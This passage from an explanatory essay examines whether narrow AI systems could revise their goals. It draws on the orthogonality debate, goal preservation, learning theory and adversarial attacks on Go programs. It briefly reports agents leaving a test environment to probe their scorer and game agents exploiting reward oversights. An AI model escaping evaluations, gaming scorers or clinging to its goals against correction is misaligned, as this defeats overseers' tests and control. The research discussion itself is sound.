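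This works only if "utility" means utility for the program. Häggström therefore also considers a version in which it means the world's pleasure minus its suffering. He accepts that the program could work out that killing everyone would reduce this quantity, but sees no reason why it would care. Similarly, a historian can know what a medieval code of honour required of a knight without feeling bound by it.

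He thinks people are more flexible because they lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, so they try out different ones until something suits them. A paperclip maximiser knows its final goal, and the closest human comparison he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

### Could moral facts supply a motive?

Häggström leaves one way for Müller and Cannon to be right. He calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and it combines three controversial views:

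- Moral realism: some moral claims are objectively true.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones.
- Moral internalism, also in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act on it.

If all three hold, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would discover that its goal was wrong and abandon it. Häggström is sceptical, but he admits that part of his reasoning would then be circular. His answer to Lindenfors relied on the idea that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order denies. He also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which goals change over time and settle at one of a limited number of end points. There would be more end points than the single one the Tall Order implies, but far fewer than the orthogonality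 thesis allows.

Even if internalism is true, it may not stop a machine from doing harm. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* considers amoralists, people who can write excellent ethics papers and feel no inclination to follow them. Strong internalists don't deny that such people could exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine was not sincere, which Dung remarks isn't comforting.

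Bostrom also anticipated the objection from moral facts. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes him as saying that by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He adds that his thesis could still hold even if some moral facts are intrinsically motivating, because an agent could be faultless in this instrumental sense without being fully rational. This reply protects the thesis, but it also confirms Müller and Cannon's claim that the thesis concerns one kind of intelligence. It remains disputed whether that kind is enough to make a machine dangerous.

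The argument about risk probably needs only a weak version of the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean roughly that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On this reading, some intelligent machines might reflect on their goals and improve them, but there would still be a risk because others might not.

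### Whether learning itself requires certain goals

Müller and Cannon's critics mostly assume that a machine can become intelligent whatever it values. The philosopher Peter Railton has questioned this. According to Dung, Railton cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that people learn to respond to the moral and other features of a situation together, so losing one ability would damage the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In evolution the two developed together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

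Like Jaeger's argument about relevance, this leaves open whether a machine would need an animal's needs in order to learn. Dung argues that critics of orthogonality must show that acquiring certain abilities requires certain final goals. Current practice gives him some reason to doubt that it does. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, engineers can choose almost any reward, as long as the system receives it often enough to learn from it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because an oversight in the scoring rewarded it.

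Video games are very different from the real world, though, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could use equally varied rewards to train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. He is also unsure how far his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways, because their final goals would be harder to identify. These qualifications are important for language models, which are pre-trained before any reinforcement learning.

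Dung also responds to the objection that people reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that our final goals might be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody abandons through reasoning. Hunger strikers cast some doubt on this, although one could say that another drive outweighs their hunger. He also makes the more modest suggestion that the processes that determine an AI system's goals may be independent of its reasoning, even if ours are not.

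### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Häggström and Dung both rely on the idea that an agent judges a change of goal by its present goal. People often conclude from this that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that conclusion. According to the paper, an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it does what the goal requires while it has the goal and no longer needs to once it has given the goal up.

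In an online debate about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day but not on the second, when she no longer wants to. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

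The disagreement depends on which goal an agent uses to assess the future. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or make ten on the first day and then switch its goal to cakes, making ten of those a day. If *V*<sub>0</sub> is its present goal and *s<sub>t</sub>* is what happens on day *t*, the machine might choose the plan with the largest total of

*V*<sub>0</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*),

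which counts only paperclips. Keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 10. But it might instead judge each day by the goal it will have on that day, and add up

*V<sub>t</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*).

Both plans then score 100, so the machine has no reason to keep its goal. Another participant in the debate pointed out that, under this second rule, the machine would do best by switching to a goal that is very easy to achieve. If it came to value each second that passed, for example, it would score 86,400 a day for doing nothing.

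Häggström's paperclip maximiser follows the first rule. A co-author of the timing paper replied that the paper assumes neither rule and doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. It claims only that abandoning them wouldn't be instrumentally irrational, and training might still produce systems that protect their goals for other reasons. The objection about Marian is still convincing if her goal is for the wall to be blue in two days' time, because she can foresee that it won't be. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory and also finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving desires, even if an agent's desires are selected at random.

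Even if the timing argument succeeds, it isn't enough for Müller and Cannon. It permits an agent to drop a goal but gives it no reason to adopt a better one, which makes Marian's overnight change of heart closer to forgetting than to moral insight.

### What has to change when the frame widens

A simpler answer to how a chess program could come to act beyond the board is that its goal determines how far it can go. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a wide variety of situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it makes the rabbit want to eat salad when it sees some. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess, has only the goal of arranging pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If its goal were to win chess matches in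 the ordinary sense, and it knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

On this view, Omohundro's computer differs from a real chess program in what it wants as well as in what it knows. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* also argues that a system with narrow desires can't develop broad ones by itself. Looking out of the window can correct someone's belief that it is raining, but it can't make them want rain unless they already want something that rain would help with. New desires therefore have to come from existing ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. This position is close to C, but it comes with a supporting argument.

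However, the outside influence can be training. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that an AI must get its first desire from somewhere. A network wants nothing until training gives it the desire to win at StarCraft. In a complex enough environment, training might also produce much broader desires that nobody specified. Whether the system developed these desires "by itself" depends on whether the training algorithm counts as part of the system.

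In the expected-utility formula, an agent can widen its frame by comparing more actions and outcomes, without revising its ends. A chess program with a model of the building it is in could discover that unplugging the kettle would prevent a power cut, and *U* would still be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Müller and Cannon's general also keeps her ends when she gives up a battle for the sake of the war, which someone else probably decided to fight. She would be revising a final goal only if she had wanted victory for its own sake and came to doubt that it was worth having. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand the scorer, which suggests that they were searching more widely for ways to do the assigned task.

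A wider frame raises questions about what the goal was. A Go program that can act only on the board never has to settle whether a win by bribery counts. Once it can bribe someone, it has to settle that question, and "win at Go" doesn't contain the answer. Häggström avoids this problem by imagining machines whose final goals are perfectly clear to them and already cover every situation. Requests to language models are usually much vaguer. If someone asks a model to raise a restaurant's rating, the model has to work out whether fake reviews would count as success. This is goal inference, so the model doesn't have to reject its goal, but it does have to give some thought to what the goal is for.

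Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a machine could reflect on its goals, and Häggström and Dung both accept this. A machine that understood the world well enough to plan a bank robbery could also consider whether winning at Go was worth robbing a bank. But Müller and Cannon have not shown that anything would lead it to change its mind. They note that in people, reflection often begins when two goals conflict, and a machine with a single final goal would have no such conflict. Current language models may not have a single final goal. Suppose developers train a model to be both helpful and honest, and a user asks it to write a reference that exaggerates a friend's qualifications. The model can refuse because honesty matters more here, but it is still weighing two goals it already had, like the adult who leaves the chessboard to look for the fire.

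## What learning theory says about training on one task

A machine can't account for smoke or power cables unless it has learned something about them. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a system trained on some examples will do well on others. It is mostly relevant to parts A and B of the claim, because it describes what a system can transfer from one task to another and what people still have to supply. One of its best-known results seems to imply that no system can learn anything useful.

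### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a spam filter checks only whether a message comes from a friend or a stranger and whether it mentions a prize. There are four kinds of message, and the filter is trained on two of them. Messages from friends that don't mention a prize are wanted, and messages from strangers that do mention one are spam. The filter must then classify the other two kinds.

There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 ways to label the four kinds of message as wanted or spam. Four of these agree with the training examples, and each matches a simple rule. The last three columns of the table give the accuracy of three filters on the two unseen kinds.

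| What is really spam | Friend, prize | Stranger, no prize | Filter that blocks strangers | Filter that blocks prizes | Filter that blocks both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from strangers | wanted | spam | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Everything with a prize | spam | wanted | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everything with either feature | spam | spam | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Only messages with both features | wanted | wanted | 50% | 50% | 0% |
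| Average | | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No other filter would do better, because any prediction about an unseen message is right under two of the four labelings and wrong under the other two.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on unseen inputs for the same number of possible targets. In cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods, a researcher holds back some of the data and picks the method that predicts it best. Even "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts it worst, does equally well over all possible targets.

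A low training error by itself guarantees nothing about error on unseen inputs, even if the training set is large and the learner is simple. Wolpert concluded in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a model to data and then uses it in the real world is implicitly making an assumption about the physical universe.

The tie between algorithms depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. If a filter can instead answer with a probability and is scored by its squared error, an answer of one half always scores 0.25, while a firm answer scores either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. Wolpert accepts that algorithms can differ in this way under other scoring rules. Those rules reward caution, though, and a cautious filter still can't identify which messages are spam.

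The no free lunch theorem gives every possible labeling equal weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are not spread evenly across these labelings. They measure structure in data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Among all possible strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Nearly all possible labelings are therefore noise, and nobody could learn anything from them. Real datasets are usually far more compressible, and neural networks also favour simple patterns.

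To test how far this preference extends, Goldblum and colleagues applied a type of network designed for photographs to tables of data from unrelated fields, including airline delays and clicks on web pages. They turned each column into a pixel, and the networks still predicted well even though the resulting images didn't resemble natural ones. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex. Even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

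These results undermine a common argument for A, that the no-free-lunch theorems show each domain needs a specially designed learner. The theorems support this only if problems in different domains share no structure. Wolpert said that learning requires an assumption about the world. Goldblum and colleagues state that assumption and give evidence for it, so they don't refute him.

They also argue that choosing the learner needs less human skill than it seems to. If a program picked the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's error on new examples of the same kind would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. A program could therefore take over some of the decisions that Kriuk lists, but it would still need the right answers for the test examples, and somebody would have to decide what counted as right.

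### When two rules fit equally well

A preference for simplicity doesn't help the spam filter choose between blocking messages from strangers and blocking messages that mention prizes, because the two rules are equally simple. More data won't help either if the two features always go together. Suppose the filter trains on 1,000 messages in which every stranger mentions a prize and no friend does. Both rules score 100% on those messages and on held-back messages from the same collection, so the usual test can't distinguish them.

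Suppose strangers send all the spam, and the filter's owner then joins a club whose members often write about prizes. The two features now agree in only half of her messages. Blocking messages from strangers still scores 100%. Blocking messages about prizes is right only when the features agree, so it scores 50%. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so which one the filter learned may have depended on its random starting values.

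D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day whether *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10 or *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so the early data fit both versions equally well. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first version, and under 5% in the second.

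They found the same problem in neural networks when they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The networks had learned different ways of recognising the same objects, which the test on ordinary photographs had not revealed.

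Underspecification differs from a better-known failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. Because the ink showed which moles the surgeons found suspicious, a model that ignored it would have scored worse in training. Every copy of that system should therefore share the fault. If a training process is only underspecified, some copies may work well in the new setting, but nobody can tell from the usual test which ones will.

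In this precise sense, B is true of narrow systems. The filter's owner knows that the sender matters and the word "prize" doesn't, but the filter can't learn this from the 1,000 messages. She could tell it directly or add examples where the two features don't occur together. If ten of the 1,000 messages had come from friends who mentioned prizes, blocking every message that mentioned a prize would have scored 99%, and training would have favoured the other rule. Varied data might include such examples by luck, even if nobody foresaw the problem.

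### A limit on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a rule learned in one domain can do in another. They define a domain more narrowly than usual, as a probability distribution over inputs together with the correct label for each input. Two people who use the same spam filter therefore count as two domains if they receive different mail or disagree about which messages are spam.

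Let *S* be the source domain, where training happens, and *T* the target domain, where someone uses the result. For every rule *h* that the learner is able to choose,

*ε<sub>T</sub>*(*h*) ≤ *ε<sub>S</sub>*(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

The terms mean the following:

- *ε<sub>T</sub>*(*h*) is the fraction of inputs that the rule gets wrong in the target domain.
- *ε<sub>S</sub>*(*h*) is the fraction it gets wrong in the source domain.
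- ½*d* measures how much the inputs have changed. To find it, take any two of the rules that the learner could choose, and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The largest difference, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*.
- *λ* is the error of the best shared rule. It is the lowest total that any single rule can achieve when one adds its error in the source domain to its error in the target domain.

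Suppose a filter gets 2% of its first user's mail wrong, and the rate at which any two rules disagree differs by at most five percentage points between the first user's mail and the second's. Suppose also that the best shared rule has an error of 0.5% for each user, so *λ* is 1%. The filter's error for the second user is then at most 2% + 5% + 1% = 8%.

The rules about strangers and prizes are an example in which *d* is large. They never disagreed in training, but they disagree on half of the mail after the owner joins the club. If the filter can learn only these two rules, ½*d* is 50%. Blocking strangers makes no errors in either setting, so *λ* is zero. The bound on the error is therefore 50%, which is the error rate of the filter that blocks prizes.

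The problem is worse when different things matter in the new domain. Suppose two users receive identical mail, 40% of it newsletters. The first user considers newsletters spam and the second wants them, but they agree about everything else. Their inputs are the same, so *d* is zero. But any rule gets each newsletter wrong for one user or the other, so *λ* is at least 40%. If *λ* is exactly 40%, a filter with an error of 2% for the first user has an error between 38% and 42% for the second. The lower limit holds because any rule's errors for the two users add up to at least *λ*, so training the filter more carefully for the first user would not help the second.

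If the users disagreed about every message, *λ* would be 100% and the bound would guarantee nothing. Ben-David and colleagues say that when the best shared rule is poor, nobody can expect to learn a good rule for the new domain from the old domain alone.

Detecting each kind of change also takes different data. We can estimate *d* from unlabelled messages, by measuring how well a program can tell one user's mail from the other's, but estimating *λ* requires labels from the new domain. A filter could therefore detect by itself that a new user receives different mail, but not that she wants different mail. This is a fairly exact version of B.

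The second user doesn't have to label everything, though. Ben-David and colleagues also consider a learner trained on a few labelled examples from the new domain and many from the old. It gives weight *α* to its error on the new examples and 1 − *α* to its error on the old ones. This weighted error differs from the true error in the new domain by at most (1 − *α*)(½*d* + *λ*), ignoring errors that come from having few examples. In the newsletter case, a weight of 0.75 on the second user's labels reduces the maximum difference from 40 percentage points to 10.

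### What a learner gains from many tasks

A learner can also prepare for tasks it has not yet encountered. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) studies a learner that trains on many related tasks. In this model, a learner's inductive bias is the set of rules it can consider. People usually supply this bias, for instance by choosing which features of the data the learner uses. In handwriting recognition, straightening tilted characters helps with every letter, so an engineer might build in that step. Baxter asked when a learner could discover such a step on its own.

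In Baxter's model, an "environment" is a collection of tasks, each with some probability of appearing. The learner receives labelled examples of several tasks drawn at random from the environment. It then looks for a set of rules that contains a good one for every task it has seen. He proved that if the learner has seen enough tasks and enough examples of each, the set will probably contain good rules for most new tasks from the same environment.

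He also worked out how tasks share the burden of learning when the learner is a neural network that is looking for useful features. If it learns *n* tasks together, the number of examples it needs of each grows in proportion to

*a* + *b*/*n*,

where *a* is the number it would need if it already knew the right features, and *b* depends on how many possible features it has to search through. Suppose, ignoring constant factors, that *a* is 50 and *b* is 10,000. A spam filter that learns from one user needs 10,050 labelled messages. If it learns from 100 users together, it needs only 150 from each, and with 10,000 users it needs 51.

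Here a system can learn what tends to matter without anyone listing it. After training on thousands of users, the filter might have learned that the sender is usually important and the font hardly ever is. A new user still has to label some messages, because *b*/*n* shrinks towards zero while *a* stays at 50. The filter needs those labels to learn which of the things people usually care about matter to this user.

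The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose the best available rule has an average error of 3% across the environment. Some new tasks could still go very badly, but at most one in ten can have a best error of 30% or more, because otherwise those tasks alone would raise the average above 3%.

Even in the easiest case Baxter's theorem allows, it takes about 130,000 tasks to guarantee with 95% confidence that a learner's average error will be within ten percentage points of its average error in training. That number is enough even for the worst case, so it is a poor guide to what a system will need in practice, and real learners may need far fewer tasks. Baxter describes an earlier experiment in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

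### What the theorems leave open about varied training data

Baxter's proof applies only when a new task comes from the same environment as the old ones, with the same probabilities. Nobody knows how to write down those probabilities for text on the internet, or how to check whether a user's unusual request belongs to the same environment. A language model does resemble the learner Baxter describes, since continuing a recipe, a legal contract and a mathematical proof are different tasks with much in common. But we can't tell whether his result helps explain why a model with broad pre-training can learn something new from a few examples.

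Goertzel's claim that language models are "closed-scope" amounts to saying that they do well inside that environment and badly outside it. Baxter's theorem doesn't support the second half, because the lack of a guarantee outside the environment doesn't imply failure there. A large *d* in the bound for new domains doesn't imply failure either. For example, the filter that blocks strangers makes no mistakes after its owner joins the club, although the bound allows it to misclassify half of her messages.

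A large *λ* does imply failure, but its size depends on what the input includes. No rule could serve both newsletter users based only on their messages. If the input also includes a note that one of them enjoys newsletters, a single rule can serve both by using the note, and *λ* may fall to zero. Users of language models often supply such notes as instructions or earlier parts of a conversation. The difficulty then lies in *d*, because the model may need to understand a note unlike any in its training. If the user writes only that she is a retired printer who misses the trade, the model has to infer that she might want a newsletter about typefaces. Theory alone can't predict how well a model will do this, so measured transfer between domains is much better evidence.

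Broad pre-training doesn't necessarily remove underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues also pre-trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random numbers. They then trained each copy further 20 times on judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. All 100 models were about equally good at this, with correlations of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgements. But they differed widely in whether they treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This shows that training on varied text can leave open whether a model will rely on gender. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't establish how underspecified today's models are.

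Goldblum and colleagues are generally optimistic about broad models, but they point out that the standard language-model architecture does a bounded amount of computation on each input. It therefore can't carry out some simple procedures for inputs of every length, and a model may learn a shortcut that works on short examples and fails on longer ones. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

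### General intelligence with the goal supplied

Baxter's learner becomes competent at more tasks, but each task still comes with its own measure of success. The same is true of the tasks in the best-known mathematical definition of general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted to exclude systems like Deep Blue, which people would have to rework if the rules of chess changed.

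They considered three ways to give an agent a goal. A programmer could build the goal in, but the agent would then be limited to that one. Someone could explain the goal in words, but they thought this assumed too much about the agent, since it doesn't work well even with dogs. They chose the third, in which the environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, that indicates how well things are going. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible and has to learn what produces it.

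Their formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

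*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weights. No program can calculate the score exactly in a finite time, so Legg and Veness (2011) constructed a test that approximates it, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Suppose an agent with the highest possible score plays chess against a child. In one environment it is rewarded for winning, and in another for the child's enjoyment. Nobody tells it which environment it is in, but it can find out from the rewards it gets, and in the second it may learn to lose narrowly. The agent is extremely general, so A is false of it. B is also false if "beforehand" means before it starts to act, although it can learn from the reward afterwards. It can also set any subgoal that helps.

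But the agent never decides whether winning or the child's enjoyment is more worth pursuing, because the reward already determines its goal. If it gave up reward for something it thought more worthwhile, its score would fall, so by this formula revising its goal would make it less intelligent. This is Müller and Cannon's instrumental intelligence, extended to every environment that a computer could simulate. Part C, in its most demanding sense, is true of this agent, but only because Legg and Hutter put the goal in the environment. Their definition doesn't show that a general agent must lack goals of its own. They accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any objective, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence.

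François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues for measuring AI against people, on tasks that matter to people, and rejects a single scale for all possible agents. Chollet also separates intelligence from skill, since a developer can give a system almost any level of skill through enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and play 100 rounds of an unfamiliar game, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent by this definition.

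In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet draws a less pessimistic lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem. Learning always needs assumptions, and he thinks people learn quickly because they are born with good ones, such as that objects persist when out of sight and that other creatures have goals. A fair comparison of machines and people should therefore give both similar starting assumptions. Chollet also distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces. In his terms, the process that trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a "skill program" for that game.

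In Chollet's definition of intelligence, as in Legg and Hutter's, the goal comes with the task. Each task includes a scoring function, and he says he doesn't try to model why a system should want a high score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that his definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build tests on, and the ARC-AGI puzzles are the result. He doesn't claim it is the one true definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

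*A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency, points out that an AI system can acquire skill on a fixed benchmark without itself constructing the space of tasks. It proposes dividing the system's gain in competence by the data, energy, development and time used, then multiplying by a measure of how well the system maintains itself. This measure introduces something like the needs that Jaeger thinks machines lack. But a robot could repair and recharge itself for years while learning only the tasks its owner set, so a high score on this measure would not be evidence that it could propose a task of its own.

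## Experiments with systems trained on a single task

Legg and Hutter's ideal agent gets its goal from outside and can look for any way of achieving it. Programs that learn a single board game work similarly on a much smaller scale, and people have tested them long enough to know a good deal about what they can and can't do.

### New moves towards a fixed goal

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo's famous 37th move in the second game went against all conventional teaching, and the program calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of it as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until this move persuaded him it was creative.

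AlphaGo could make that estimate because one of its neural networks, the policy network, had learned from thousands of expert human games to give a probability to each possible next move. Another, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a given position. AlphaGo then improved by playing thousands of games against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned without human games, starting with only the rules. In chess, it became known for sacrificing pieces for lasting pressure on its opponent.

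Programs of this kind find new moves by searching. Before moving, the program explores many possible continuations of the game, and at each step it has to choose which move to explore next. Roughly, it chooses the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average estimated chance of winning after the move, and *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move. *N* is how many times the search has passed through the position, *n* is how many of those times it tried the move, and *c* is a constant.

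Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has passed through a position 10,000 times, trying an obvious move with a *P* of 0.5 on 9,000 of them. The second term is about 0.006 for that move and 0.01 for a move with a *P* of 0.0001 that the search has never tried. If the two moves look equally good otherwise, the search tries the unlikely one next. If that move leads to promising positions, its *Q* rises and the search keeps coming back to it.

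Training then builds the discovery into the network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in KataGo, a later Go program that anyone can download. The policy part of its network learns to imitate the results of the search, so the next search starts with better guesses. The value part learns to predict who wins. After enough games, the program may play moves that nobody taught it.

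The rules of Go determine who has won, and nothing in this process can change them, so move 37 was a new means in the sense of part C.

### Small changes to a familiar game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method at the time, on the standard game. They then changed the layout and tested A3C without further training. They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect and plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The table gives average scores.

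| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in new places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so the table doesn't show how far its performance fell. A3C's training was short and didn't always succeed even on a smaller version of the game, which might explain some of its low scores. The Schema Network was scored before the changes, and moving the paddle or adding a wall made little difference to its score.

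Another test measured more directly whether a system had learned what matters. Hitting most bricks earned a point, but hitting bricks of two colours lost a point. The bad bricks appeared in random places during training but were all on one side in the test, so a player who had learned that colour mattered would aim at the other side. The Schema Network mostly did this and averaged 5.8 points. A3C did not favour either side and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 when given object labels.

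The Schema Network, however, received a list of objects with their parts and positions, so it never had to discover the paddle from the pixels. People had already decided part of what to represent, which fits part B. But A3C did badly even when it received similar information, so a good description of the screen wasn't enough.

Methods newer than A3C have a similar weakness. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games so that researchers could run this kind of test more widely. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to test several algorithms and network designs. The agents' performance dropped sharply even when a change made the game easier, but human players' performance did not. Blüml and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents learning shortcuts, which are patterns that go along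 with success in training but have little to do with why an action works.

### Losing at the game it was trained for

A narrow system can be unreliable even when nobody changes the game. Wang and colleagues beat KataGo on an ordinary Go board under the rules it had trained on.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes "adversaries", networks trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network to see how it would respond, but had no access to its weights. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely.

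The researchers then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to possible positions before each move, enough to play much better than any human. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

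Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

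KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The existing adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold:

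- Practising more ring positions did not protect a KataGo network from May 2024. A new adversary won 56% of games against it, even at 65,536 visits.
- Nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and an adversary produced a version that beat the earlier adversaries. The last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
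- A Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network, lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

More search helps somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group, reports that one adversary's win rate against a December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The defences also made new attacks harder to find, and networks released since May 2024 may be harder to beat. But none of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tried gave KataGo a general idea of how a ring of stones can be captured, which a beginner gets from a short explanation. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its practice games but failed on others that looked much the same to people.

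Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself gets little practice against styles it would never adopt. Under Ben-David and colleagues' theory, a new opponent can count as a new domain, because the positions come from a different distribution even though the rules and the goal are the same. A is therefore truer of KataGo than the label "Go program" suggests, since KataGo had mastered something closer to Go against opponents like itself.

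### Learning the wrong goal

KataGo failed at its task, but a system can also stay competent and do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

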